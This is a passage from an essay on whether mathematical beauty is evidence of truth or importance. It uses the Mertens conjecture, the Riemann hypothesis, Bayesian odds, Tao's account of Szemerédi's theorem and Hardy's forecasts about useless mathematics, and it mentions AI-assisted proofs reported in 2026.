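Four fifth powers are enough. Two decades later Noam Elkies found that three fourth powers are enough too, and in 1988 Roger Frye found the smallest example:

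95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Euler's rule holds for cubes, fails for fourth and fifth powers, and remains an open question for sixth powers and above. Euler was extending a pattern, which is close to reasoning from beauty, but a person can extend a pattern without finding it beautiful. The case is therefore better evidence about neat patterns than about aesthetic judgement.

### The Mertens conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis

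The Mertens conjecture concerns the Möbius function, *μ*(*n*). Its value is 0 if *n* is divisible by a square larger than 1. Otherwise it is 1 if *n* has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For *n* from 1 to 10 the values are 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1. The function *M*(*x*) is the running total of these values, so *M*(10) = −1. The conjecture states that the total never strays as far from zero as the square root of *x*:

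|*M*(*x*)| < √*x* for every *x* greater than 1.

Mathematicians cared about this because it implies the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points of the complex plane. The Riemann hypothesis states that all these other zeros lie on the *critical line*, which consists of the numbers with real part ½. Odlyzko and te Riele, in *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture*, derive the link from the formula

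1/*ζ*(*s*) = *s* ∫₁^∞ *M*(*x*)/*x*ˢ⁺¹ d*x*,

which holds at first when *σ*, the real part of *s*, is greater than 1. If |*M*(*x*)| is less than √*x*, the fraction inside the integral is smaller in size than 1/*x*^(*σ*+½), and the integral stays finite whenever *σ* is greater than ½. Then 1/*ζ*(*s*) is finite everywhere to the right of the critical line. It would be infinite at a zero of *ζ*, so there are no zeros on that side. The symmetry *ξ*(*s*) = *ξ*(1 − *s*) pairs every zero on the left with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

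Belief in the Mertens conjecture came from tables. Thomas Stieltjes claimed in 1885 to have a proof that *M*(*x*)/√*x* stays between fixed bounds, but he never published one. His papers contained a table of *M*, which later editors took to be the basis of his claim. Franz Mertens published a 50-page table in 1897 with every value up to 10,000. *Some Historical and other Notes about the Mertens Conjecture* (te Riele, 1985) reproduces the German passage in which Mertens calls the inequality very probable "as induction teaches", that is, by generalising from the cases he had computed. He inferred that the Riemann hypothesis was also very probable. The passages that te Riele quotes contain no appeal to beauty.

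Robert von Sterneck extended the table to five million and proposed a stronger law, that |*M*(*x*)| is less than half of √*x* for all *x* above 200. He called it "extremely probable". The law first fails at *x* = 7,725,030,629, where *M*(*x*) is 43,947 and half of √*x* is just over 43,946.

Experts had begun to doubt the Mertens conjecture itself in 1942, when Albert Ingham showed that it would also require exact whole-number relations among the heights of the zeta function's zeros, for instance one height being the sum of two others. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, *M*(*x*)/√*x* behaves like a sum of waves, one for each zero above the real axis, with the zero's height setting the wave's frequency. The sizes of the waves add up to infinity, so if enough of them crest at the same *x*, the total can be as large as one likes. Only such relations among the heights could prevent this. Since there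 was no reason to expect them, most experts concluded that the conjecture was probably false.

Odlyzko and te Riele proved them right. They computed the first 2,000 zeros to about 100 digits and used a new algorithm to find places where many of the larger waves nearly peak together. They showed that *M*(*x*)/√*x* rises above 1.06, and falls below −1.009, for arbitrarily large *x*. They did not find a specific *x* at which the conjecture fails, and nobody has since. Their 1985 data placed the first failure below e^(3.21 × 10⁶⁴) (Kim and Nguyen, *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, 2025). Later work lowered this limit to e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a number with more than eight billion billion digits (*A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums*, 2025).

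The Riemann hypothesis, which Mertens had inferred from his false conjecture, is true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with its model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, reports that the proof had passed the checks by the next day.

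Beauty may have contributed to this success. Ivić, in *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis*, written when the question was open, mentions that Felix Klein and others thought a sense of beauty and symmetry had inspired Bernhard Riemann. Ivić adds that Riemann's unpublished notes show he computed several of the zeros, so he also had numerical evidence. Riemann himself called the hypothesis only "very probable".

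Ivić also described a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn built from pieces similar to the zeta function. It has the same kind of symmetry, which exchanges *s* and 1 − *s*, and infinitely many of its zeros lie on the critical line. But it also has zeros off the line, including one near 0.8085 + 85.6993*i*. The symmetry guarantees that each zero has a mirror image on the other side of the line, but it doesn't force the zeros to lie on the line. Ivić thought the most likely explanation for the zeros off the line was that this function, unlike the zeta function, can't be written as a product over the primes. Someone who believed the Riemann hypothesis only because the symmetry was beautiful would have wrongly believed the same thing about the Davenport–Heilbronn function.

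### Foam, points and spheres

In 1887 the physicist Lord Kelvin asked how to divide space into cells of equal volume with the least wall area, as an ideal foam would. He proposed copies of a single cell with fourteen slightly curved faces. In 1993 Denis Weaire and Robert Phelan used a computer to find a foam with about 0.3 per cent less wall area. Their foam is less uniform than Kelvin's because it mixes two kinds of cell, one with twelve faces and one with fourteen.

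Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Physics World calls "deceptively simple" because it is easy to state. Square grids give many such pairs. In a grid of whole-number points, a point well inside the grid has twelve neighbours at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five makes these distances 1. Distances whose squares can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give even more pairs. With the best choice, the number of pairs grows like *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) for some constant *c*, which is only slightly faster than *n* itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can beat this rate of growth, and mathematicians expected him to be right, according to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026). In May 2026 a model built by OpenAI disproved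 the conjecture using ideas from algebraic number theory, as Physics World reports in *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026).

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture states that any four-dimensional shape that matches the ordinary sphere under continuous stretching, and on which one can do calculus, also matches it *smoothly*, that is, without creases. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) lists its settled relatives, all of which turned out true. Stephen Smale proved the Poincaré conjecture in dimensions five and above in 1961, Michael Freedman proved the version for continuous stretching in four dimensions in 1982, and Grigori Perelman proved the three-dimensional case in 2002–2003. The smooth four-dimensional version is false. In papers dated 4 December 2026, OpenAI constructed "exotic"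 four-dimensional spheres that match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026). Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes two proofs by quite different routes. One uses tools that Morrison had helped to develop, and the other has a version in Lean.

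Topologists had good reason to think that the four-dimensional case could go either way, because John Milnor had found exotic seven-dimensional spheres in 1956. The true cases form a tidy pattern only if one leaves out the smooth versions in higher dimensions, and anyone who trusted that pattern would have guessed wrong.

### How much a beautiful conjecture should raise confidence

These cases prove that neat conjectures can be false, which nobody seriously disputes. The harder question is whether beauty makes truth more likely, and Bayes' rule states what that would take. Write *T* for "the conjecture is true", *F* for "it is false" and *B* for "mathematicians judge it beautiful". Then

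P(*T* given *B*) = P(*B* given *T*) P(*T*) / [P(*B* given *T*) P(*T*) + P(*B* given *F*) P(*F*)].

Suppose, for illustration, that true and false conjectures are equally common, and that mathematicians find 30 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones beautiful. Out of 100 true and 100 false conjectures, they find 30 true ones and 20 false ones beautiful. A conjecture they find beautiful is therefore true with probability 30/50, or 0.6, and one they don't find beautiful is true with probability 70/150, or about 0.47.

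Learning that a conjecture is beautiful multiplies the odds that it is true by the ratio of the two percentages, here 1.5. If the ratio were 1, beauty would carry no information about whether the conjecture is true.

Poincaré's remark suggests a ratio close to 1 for sudden insights. If "almost always" means 95 per cent, then 95 per cent of his false ideas were elegant. Even if all his true ideas were elegant, the ratio is only 100/95, and an elegant idea that started with an even chance of being true ends up with a chance of about 51 per cent. So once an idea has arrived, its elegance is almost no evidence that it is true. The sieve may still be useful, because the ideas that never reached him may have been far worse.

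We can use the same arithmetic to compare beauty with other evidence. A computer search for counterexamples never rejects a true conjecture, so if one false conjecture in ten survives the search, surviving multiplies the odds that a conjecture is true by 10.

| Chance of truth beforehand | After hearing that it is beautiful (invented ratio of 1.5) | After it survives the search (invented ratio of 10) |
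|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 53% |
| 50% | 60% | 91% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% |

One can multiply by both ratios only if the two kinds of evidence are independent, and often they aren't. A mathematician may find a conjecture beautiful partly because it fits known theorems or has held in every case checked so far. If she has already counted that evidence, counting the beauty too would count some of it twice.

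Nappo, Cangiotti and Sisti (2022) point out in *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* that the ordinary rules of probability seem to require a probability of 0 or 1 for any statement that can be settled by proof, since logic alone fixes the answer. This difficulty doesn't arise in the example above, because 0.6 is just the share of beautiful conjectures that are true. A mathematician who doesn't know whether a particular beautiful conjecture is true can use that share as a guide.

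### Why the remembered record looks so good

A mathematician would naturally estimate these percentages from memory, but memory is a poor sample. To take another invented example, suppose mathematicians once called 100 conjectures beautiful, and 50 turned out true and 50 false. The true ones became theorems, acquired names and entered textbooks, so people remember 45 of them but only 10 of the false ones. Because of survivorship bias again, 82 per cent of the 55 remembered conjectures are true, compared with 50 per cent of all 100.

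Comparing beautiful conjectures with plain ones can correct for the forgetting. Suppose that of 100 plain conjectures 40 were true and 60 false, and that people forget the true and false ones at the same rates as they do for beautiful conjectures. They then remember 36 true and 12 false ones, a success rate of 75 per cent. Both success rates are inflated, but the odds for the beautiful conjectures (45 to 10) are still one and a half times the odds for the plain ones (36 to 12), as they were before the forgetting. The comparison fails if people forget false conjectures more readily when they are beautiful, or if they start to call a conjecture beautiful only after someone has proved it.

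The false conjectures in this section are a biased sample too. People remember the Mertens conjecture and Euler's because they lasted so long, and a list of famous failures can't show how often beautiful conjectures fail. Poincaré's remark is more useful than most testimony on this point because he kept track of his errors.

If mathematicians had rated open conjectures for beauty beforehand, 2026 would have been an ideal year to check whether the beautiful ones were more often true. Pagel counts about three famous open problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, and thirteen in 2026, all thirteen with the help of AI. The conjectures disproved in 2026 included the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, both of which had been widely believed.

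### Does the structure of mathematics favour neat statements?

The best argument that beauty and truth are connected is that mathematics has a great deal of structure. When a short, exact statement holds in many cases, there is probably a reason other than coincidence, and that reason probably covers all the other cases too.

For example, the sums of the first one, two, three, four and five odd numbers are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. These match *n*², which has no coefficients to adjust. A formula of the form *an*⁴ + *bn*³ + *cn*² + *dn* + *e* can match any five numbers if its five coefficients are chosen to fit, so matching these sums would be no evidence for it. But it would be a remarkable accident for *n*² to match them if there were no law behind it. On this view, preferring simple formulas is a sensible precaution.

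The precaution can go wrong. Mark some points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, placing the points so that no three lines cross at the same place inside. With one, two, three, four and five points, the lines cut the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The obvious guess for six points is 32, but the answer is 31. The correct formula is

(*n*⁴ − 6*n*³ + 23*n*² − 18*n* + 24)/24,

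which is exactly what one gets by fitting five coefficients to the first five values. There was a reason behind the numbers all along, and it led to the ugly formula instead of the powers of two.

The argument from structure is also limited, because it shows only that neat statements are true more often than random ones, which nobody proposes as conjectures. Euler's rule, the Mertens inequality and Erdős's bound were all neat. A mathematician usually has to choose between two neat possibilities, or between a neat statement and its denial, and the general orderliness of mathematics doesn't favour either.

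How neat a conjecture looks depends partly on how it is stated. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every positive number *ε*, |*M*(*x*)| is at most some constant times *x*^(½ + *ε*). This looks less neat than |*M*(*x*)| < √*x*, which is false, while the Riemann hypothesis is widely believed to be true. But the hypothesis looks very neat when stated as "all the nontrivial zeros lie on one line".

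### Checked cases, related theorems and chance

Mathematicians looking for evidence short of proof usually start by checking cases. By Pagel's account, computers had confirmed the Riemann hypothesis for the first 12 trillion zeros. But checked cases can mislead when the effect that breaks a conjecture grows very slowly. Ivić gives the example of li *x*, a formula that approximates the number of primes up to *x*. Gauss noticed that it always seemed to give slightly too large a number, and it does so for every *x* that anyone has computed. But John Littlewood proved that it eventually gives too small a number, and te Riele showed that this happens somewhere below 6.69 × 10³⁷⁰. Such effects often depend on log log *x*, which barely changes when billions more cases are checked. It is about 3.1 when *x* is 7.8 billion and only 4.2 when *x* is 10³⁰.

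Theorems about similar objects can be better evidence, because they suggest why a conjecture might be true. In 1973 Pierre Deligne proved André Weil's conjecture that a close analogue of the Riemann hypothesis holds for certain geometrical objects. Nappo and colleagues quote one expert who said such results provided "some of the best reasons for believing" the Riemann hypothesis, and cite another who rated them above the numerical evidence.

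They also explain why some analogies deserve more trust than others, using the formula for solids that Wells's readers ranked highly. George Pólya reached it by noticing an algebraic pattern. A polygon has as many corners (*V*) as edges (*E*) and one face (*F*), so *V* − *E* + *F* = 1. Continuing the alternating signs into three dimensions, with *S* for the number of solids, gives *V* − *E* + *F* − *S* = 1, which is right (for a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 − 1 = 1).

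An argument based on Augustin-Louis Cauchy's starts instead by removing one face of the cube and flattening the rest, which keeps every corner and edge. One then divides the flat figure into triangles and removes them one at a time. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or a corner, two edges and a face, and neither changes *V* − *E* + *F*. The value is 1 at the end, so it was 1 for the flattened cube and 2 for the whole one. None of these steps seems to depend on the solid being a cube. The alternating signs are arguably the prettier idea, but Nappo and colleagues consider this argument much stronger, because it draws on what solids have in common, whereas the signs could have been an accident of notation.

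An analogy can also show that apparent evidence against a conjecture is misleading. The zeta function on the critical line closely resembles certain polynomials that come from random matrices, and the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis has been proved for these polynomials. *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis* (2022) uses this to dismiss several old grounds for doubt. Suspicious behaviour in the zeta function can't be a sign that the hypothesis fails if the polynomials behave the same way.

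For the two conjectures about *M*(*x*), the most successful guide was the assumption that there is no hidden pattern. If the values of *μ*(*n*) behave like coin tosses, with +1 for heads and −1 for tails, the total after *n* tosses is usually around √*n* in size. But *Randomness of Mobius coefficents and brownian motion* (2021) points out that, over an endless run of tosses, the total is certain to reach the order of √(2*n* log log *n*), which is larger than √*n*. So the Mertens conjecture should fail, but only at an enormous *n*, because log log *n* grows so slowly. On the same assumption, the total always stays within the blurred bound, so the Riemann hypothesis should hold. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, similarly describes the hypothesis as the claim that the primes are spread out almost as if each whole number *x* had been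 made prime by chance, with probability 1/ln *x*.

Before the Mertens conjecture was disproved, I. J. Good and R. F. Churchhouse used random signs to predict how large *M*(*x*) becomes. Odlyzko and te Riele doubted the exact prediction, because the zeros of the zeta function, not random signs, determine *M*(*x*). But the random-sign model gave the right answer for both conjectures, while a preference for the sharper inequality would have given the wrong answer for one of them.

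## Does beauty pick out the results that turn out to matter?

Most true mathematical statements are unimportant, like the fact that 8712 is four times its own reversal, so mathematicians would have to choose among them even if they knew which statements were true. Hardy thought that beauty and importance go together to some extent, since he held that a theorem's beauty depends a great deal on its seriousness. Checking this requires deciding what it means for a result to matter. A result can lead to further good mathematics (fruitfulness), be useful outside mathematics, or help people understand something.

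A result can do one of these without the others. In 1908 Hardy wrote to the journal *Science* about heredity, because some people supposed that a dominant trait must spread through a population. Suppose that a gene comes in two versions, that a share *p* of all copies are version A, and that the remaining share *q* = 1 − *p* are version B. If people pair off at random, a child gets two A's with probability *p*², one of each with probability 2*pq*, and two B's with probability *q*². The share of A's among the children is therefore

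*p*² + ½ × 2*pq* = *p*(*p* + *q*) = *p*,

the same as among their parents. Hardy called the point very simple, and as mathematics it is. But geneticists still start from it, and it may be the most widely used thing he ever published.

### Understanding as the product

The American geometer William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, made the best-known case for valuing understanding in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). He measured mathematicians' success by whether people come to think more clearly and effectively about mathematics, not by the theorems they turn out. He observed that people who get a computer to print the first 10,000 primes often find that they didn't want the list. He thought that the quarrel over Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its correctness, because mathematicians already knew that the theorem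 was true and wanted to know why.

He used the derivative of a function to illustrate what understanding adds. One can think of it as the slope of a tangent, a speed, the best straight-line approximation near a point, or what one sees when looking at the graph under an ever stronger microscope. These ideas start to look the same when written out formally, but each helps a person see different things.

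By this standard, a proof can settle a famous question and still leave most of the work undone. Srivastava imagines a machine producing a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. (The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2.) Mathematicians would have been certain of the theorem but lacked the ideas that made the real proof important. The Riemann hypothesis was in a similar position in November 2026. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that the hypothesis is true and fully explaining why, and argues that only people who understand why a method works can apply it to the next problem. Three days after the computer check, the mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a joint project whose aims included a proof people can read.

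Thurston was also defending himself. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics, citing his work as an example of a grand insight with "beautiful but insufficient hints". In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they warned him against generalising from his own experience, since a mathematician of his ability could understand things informally that others could not. A result can also matter a great deal to an engineer who doesn't understand it.

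### Tao's story of one theorem

Terence Tao's *What is good mathematics?* (2007) gives an open-ended list of twenty-one ways for mathematics to be good, with separate entries for beauty, elegance, depth, usefulness, rigour and good exposition. He also includes good taste, by which he means choosing a research goal that is interesting in itself and bears on important questions. He sees no single scale for ranking these qualities and warns against pursuing only one or two of them. In one of his imagined examples, a field declines despite its beautiful work because its mathematicians revere its classical results and keep finding shorter and more elegant proofs of them, but prove nothing really new.

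He suggests that the qualities are connected because good work of one kind tends to lead to good work of other kinds. His evidence is the history of Szemerédi's theorem. An arithmetic progression is a run of numbers with equal steps, such as the primes 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29. Szemerédi proved that any set that includes a positive share of the whole numbers, even one in a million, contains arithmetic progressions of every length.

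| Step in the story | Tao's description | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bartel van der Waerden, 1927: if one colours the whole numbers with finitely many colours, some colour contains progressions of every length | "very elegant" | Paul Erdős and Pál Turán asked how sparse a set could be, and in 1936 proposed what became Szemerédi's theorem |
| Felix Behrend, 1946: a fairly dense set with no progression of length three | "elegant" | It refuted the boldest version of their conjectures and showed that simple methods would fail |
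| Klaus Roth, 1953: the theorem for length three | "beautifully elegant" | Many people tried to extend the method to longer progressions, without full success for decades |
| Endre Szemerédi, 1975: the theorem for every length | "remarkably intricate" | A lemma (a stepping-stone result) from the proof found uses across graph theory and computer science |
| Hillel Furstenberg, 1977: a second proof, by quite different means | "radically different" | Many further theorems, some with no other known proof |

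The proofs that mathematicians called beautiful were not always the most influential. The proof that Tao found intricate and hard to follow contained Szemerédi's regularity lemma, the most widely used tool to come out of this work. The lemma shows that one can sort the points of any very large network into a limited number of groups so that the links between most pairs of groups look random. Roth's beautiful argument was also influential, but for a long time nobody could extend it beyond progressions of length three.

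In 2004 Tao and Ben Green drew on ideas from several of these proofs to show that the primes contain arithmetic progressions of every length. They needed a construction from a paper that Daniel Goldston and Cem Yıldırım had retracted because of an unrelated error. Tao concludes that mathematics can be valuable to later, rigorous work without being correct in every detail.

Tao admits that it is hard to predict which work will have such a future, but he thinks mathematicians have some sense that a piece of work is "on to something". However, he chose a successful example that he had taken part in, so survivorship bias could explain why good work seems to lead to more good work.

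Inglis and Aberdein read Tao as saying that mathematicians acquire their aesthetic sense through experience of how mathematics develops. They object that students also appreciate some proofs, despite having hardly any such experience. If appreciation came from knowing which kinds of work tend to lead somewhere, students should not have it.

Tao could reply that students enjoy a proof without being able to tell what it will lead to. Nobody has shown that students can tell, and those who rated Cantor's proof did not even find it more beautiful when they understood it better. This reply defends his account but weakens the case for beauty as a guide. If enjoying a proof differs from sensing that it will lead to something important, that sense may be ordinary expert judgement, in which case its successes are no evidence for beauty.

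### Why beautiful results might matter more

Hardy thought surprise contributed to a proof's beauty. Surprise often comes from a link between distant ideas, and Hardy thought such links also made a theorem serious. Furstenberg's proof is an example. He noticed that questions about progressions in a set of whole numbers resemble questions about a system that changes by a fixed rule, such as how often it returns to a state close to where it began. The connection was unexpected, and Furstenberg and his colleagues used it to prove many other theorems.

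Short arguments are also easier to reuse. In any group of six people, either three all know one another or three are all strangers. Frank Ramsey proved that the same holds for any number *k* in place of three if the group is large enough. The smallest group size that works is called *R*(*k*), so *R*(3) = 6. In 1947 Erdős showed that *R*(*k*) is at least 2^(*k*/2) by imagining a coin toss for every pair to decide whether they know each other, instead of designing a particular group.

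If a fair coin toss decides whether each pair among 32 people are acquaintances or strangers, there are 64,512,240 ways to choose ten of the people, and each ten contains 45 pairs. The chance that all 45 tosses agree is 2/2⁴⁵, so the average number of tens who are all acquainted or all strangers is about 0.000004. Because this average is below 1, some outcomes contain no such ten, and *R*(10) is therefore more than 32.

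Timothy Gowers, in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), notes that Erdős's 1947 lower bound for Ramsey numbers is famous although it was not difficult, had few direct applications and did not solve a long-standing problem. Its fame comes from the idea of choosing at random, which anyone who has seen the proof can try on other problems. Gowers remembers the whole proof as an instruction to colour randomly and do the obvious calculations, an example of what Poincaré called economy of thought.

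Gowers adds Atiyah's argument that mathematicians produce far more than anyone can remember, so the results that last are the ones people can organise coherently and explain concisely. If so, beauty is partly a cause of importance. An ugly result of equal merit may drop out of use because nobody can remember it.

### Admired work attracts help

Beauty can also help make a subject important simply by attracting more people to work on it. Suppose that two subjects are equally rich, with each person in either finding one good result every five years, and that the prettier subject attracts 30 people and the plainer one 10. After ten years the prettier subject has produced 60 good results and the plainer one 20. A historian would see a threefold difference and might credit the mathematicians' taste for picking the richer subject, although their taste had only affected where people worked. In this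 example, dividing by the number of people shows that the subjects were equally productive. In practice the prettier subject may also attract the ablest people and the most money, which are harder to correct for.

Thurston described something close to a natural experiment from his early work on foliations, which divide a space into thin layers like the pages of a book. He proved a series of dramatic theorems, and within a couple of years people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised each other and their students to keep out because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He believed that many interesting and approachable questions remained, and that neighbouring subjects would have advanced sooner if people had stayed. He blamed his papers, which were too hard for newcomers to read, and a system of credit in which he had left others too little to prove.

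When William Thurston turned from foliations to three-dimensional spaces, he changed how he presented his work. He sent out notes that tried to convey how he thought, and the mailing list grew to about 1,200 people. Readers called the notes beautiful and complained that they had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section. Many groups ran seminars on them. The comparison is rough because the two subjects differ, but it suggests that the number of people who take up a subject depends on how a mathematician presents the work as well as on how good it is.

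Thurston gave three reasons why mathematicians often become more productive after proving a theorem that others admire. They gain confidence, and colleagues take them more seriously and involve them more in the field. The third reason, and the only one that concerns the theorem's own merits, is that the breakthrough usually contains a way of thinking that works on other problems.

Prizes add to this effect. Inglis and Aberdein looked at the first eleven citations for the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, first awarded in 2003. Nine described the winner or the work as "deep", and the other two praised beauty and ingenuity. The citations show how committees justify their choices, but committees write them after the work has succeeded, so they are no evidence that anyone's sense of beauty picked the winners early. The word "deep" is also ambiguous. Hardy treated depth as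 part of seriousness, while the mathematicians Inglis and Aberdein surveyed used "deep" much as they used "beautiful".

One line about *Proofs from THE BOOK* raised pure mathematicians' opinion of a proof, and a prize carries far more weight. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes Thurston as saying, when he accepted a prize in 2012, that mathematics "only exists in a living community". If he was right, nobody can entirely separate a result's importance from what people chose to do with it.

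### Hardy's useless mathematics

The historical record is most informative where someone wrote down a judgement before the outcome was known, as Hardy did in 1940. He held that the beautiful mathematics of Fermat, Gauss and Riemann was almost wholly useless, and that "it is what is commonplace and dull that counts for practical life". He wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for the theory of numbers or relativity, and that it seemed very unlikely anyone would for many years. He called ballistics and aerodynamics, which did have military uses, "repulsively ugly and intolerably dull".

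Hardy's forecast failed first for relativity. In the winter of 1938–39, before he published his book, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² to work out the energy that a splitting uranium nucleus releases, though fission itself was discovered by experiment. The first atomic bombs followed in 1945. Hardy also claimed that real mathematics has no effects on war, which was already false. In 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski had used the theory of permutations, a branch of group theory, to work out the wiring of the German army's Enigma cipher machine. Hardy couldn't have known this because the work stayed secret for decades, and secrecy, like forgetting, can hide evidence that a result was useful.

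Number theory took longer to become useful. Hardy argued that an engineer never needs large numbers and could be perfectly happy with the primes below 1,000,000,000. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the RSA cipher, which now uses primes about 300 digits long. Knill (2018) explains in *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* that the cipher relies on a generalisation of a result Fermat found in 1640: if a prime *p* does not divide *a*, then *a*^(*p*−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by *p*.

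A toy version uses the primes 3 and 11. The receiver multiplies them to get 33, and publishes 33 together with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it and keeps the remainder on division by 33:

4³ = 64 = 33 + 31, so the message is 31.

The receiver raises 31 to a secret power, 7, and again keeps the remainder, which is 4. Together, the sender and receiver have raised 4 to the power 3 × 7 = 21. By Fermat's theorem, 4² leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, and 4¹⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by 11. So 4²⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by both, and therefore by 33. Multiplying by 4 once more gives remainder 4, the original message. An eavesdropper who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the 7, so the cipher's security depends on how hard it is to factor the published number.

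Hardy also took comfort in the idea that number theory was remote enough from human affairs to stay "gentle and clean". *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* uses an attack on another cryptographic method from number theory, the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, as an example of mathematicians deliberately violating people's privacy.

Hardy's taste in subjects holds up better than his forecast. He loved number theory, and it became useful, which he thought it never would. But a mathematician who avoided ballistics because Hardy found it ugly would have ignored a subject that changed mathematics itself. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, because it needed tables of artillery trajectories. Computers descended from such machines later refuted Euler's conjecture on fifth powers and checked the cases of the four-colour theorem.

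Hardy deserves some credit for caution. He remarked that nobody had foreseen the use of matrices and groups in physics, wrote that "time may change all this", and said he was describing only the evidence so far. His letter on heredity contradicts his statement that he had never done anything useful, but it fits his rule that useful mathematics is dull.

### Monsters, theology and puzzles

Hermite's "dread and horror" of continuous functions without derivatives comes from a letter he wrote to Stieltjes in 1893. Karl Weierstrass had presented the standard example in 1872. One version adds up waves:

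cos(*πx*) + ½ cos(13*πx*) + ¼ cos(13² *πx*) + …

Each wave in the sum is half as high as the one before, so the sum converges to a continuous curve. But each wave also oscillates 13 times as fast, which makes it six and a half times as steep. Weierstrass proved that the curve has no definite slope anywhere.

In 1899 Poincaré complained that logic sometimes produces monsters. He wrote that people used to invent functions for some practical purpose, but now invented them to find fault with their fathers' reasoning, and that nothing more would ever come of these new functions. He made this prediction in the same period that he was writing about beauty as a guide to the useful.

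Poincaré's dismissal of functions without derivatives proved wrong within a few years. A grain of pollen in water jitters because molecules strike it from all sides. In the idealised version of this Brownian motion, the distance the grain typically travels in a time *t* is proportional to √*t*, so its average speed is proportional to 1/√*t*. Over a hundredth of the time, the grain covers a tenth of the distance, at ten times the speed. As *t* shrinks, the average speed grows without limit, so the grain has no definite speed at any instant and its path has no derivative. Jean Perrin, who measured real grains, wrote in 1913 that it would be a mistake to see such functions as mere curiosities, since nature suggests them. In 1900, Poincaré himself had examined a thesis by Louis Bachelier that used the same random motion to model prices on the Paris stock exchange.

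In 1923 Norbert Wiener made the theory of Brownian motion rigorous. In 1931 Stefan Banach and Stefan Mazurkiewicz showed that, in a precise sense, nearly all continuous functions have no derivative at any point, so the functions that horrified Hermite are the typical ones. In 1975 Benoît Mandelbrot coined the word "fractal" for shapes that stay rough however closely one looks, including the graph of Weierstrass's function and models of coastlines.

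A more famous story about mistaken taste is weaker. Paul Gordan (1837–1912) was the leading expert on invariants, expressions that keep their value when the variables are changed in certain ways. For example, replacing *x* by *x* + *y* in *ax*² + *bxy* + *cy*² leaves *b*² − 4*ac* unchanged. In 1868 Gordan showed by calculation that, for polynomials in two variables, a finite number of invariants generate all the others. Twenty years later David Hilbert proved the same for any number of variables without calculating the invariants. Gordan supposedly said of Hilbert's proof, "This is not mathematics, it is theology."

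Hilbert's proof uses what we now call his basis theorem. According to the theorem, as stated in *Mathematics or Theology?* (Olszewski 2012), any infinite list of such polynomials contains a finite number from which one can build all the rest by multiplying them by polynomials and adding the results.

Simple products of *x* and *y* illustrate what Gordan might have disliked. If someone writes down one product after another, never using a multiple of an earlier one, the list has to end, but the first entry doesn't always determine when. If the list starts with *xy*, for example, every later entry must be a power of *x* alone or of *y* alone. The next entries could be *x*¹⁰⁰⁰, *x*⁹⁹⁹ and so on down, followed by powers of *y*.

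According to *Algebra 1 versus Algebra 2* (2007), the earliest source that the historian and philosopher Colin McLarty knew of for the remark attributed to Gordan was Max Noether's obituary of him, which appeared about 25 years after Hilbert's proof. McLarty thinks that Gordan did say it, but what Gordan wrote at the time is more reliable evidence. Olszewski describes Gordan's referee report on Hilbert's 1890 paper, which called the theorems important and correct but objected to the proof. Hilbert's first version of the proof had been faulty. So Gordan recognised a result that mattered even though he disliked how Hilbert had reached it, and in 1899 he published a simpler proof. If he misjudged anything, it was the method, since proofs that something exists without constructing it became routine in modern algebra.

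The low standing of combinatorics is a better example of a community misjudging importance. Combinatorics, which includes Ramsey's theorem, deals with counting and arranging finite things. Gowers roughly divides mathematicians into those who mainly build theories and those who mainly solve problems. In 2000 he thought that the theory-builders' subjects were much more fashionable, and that many theory-builders saw combinatorics as a collection of isolated puzzles without direction, depth, connections or applications. Hardy made similar criticisms of chess problems.

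Gowers replied that general principles, such as "choose at random", organise combinatorics in the way that general theorems organise other subjects. A result in combinatorics may be out of reach for anyone who hasn't absorbed the idea behind an earlier result, even if it doesn't logically depend on that result. The subject also had close links with computer science, though the programme committee of the 1998 International Congress of Mathematicians had left these off its list of connections between fields. He pointed out that people in one culture make decisions about careers in the other, and that research students can be pressed to work in subjects that don't suit them. Such decisions would make the low opinion of a subject partly come true.

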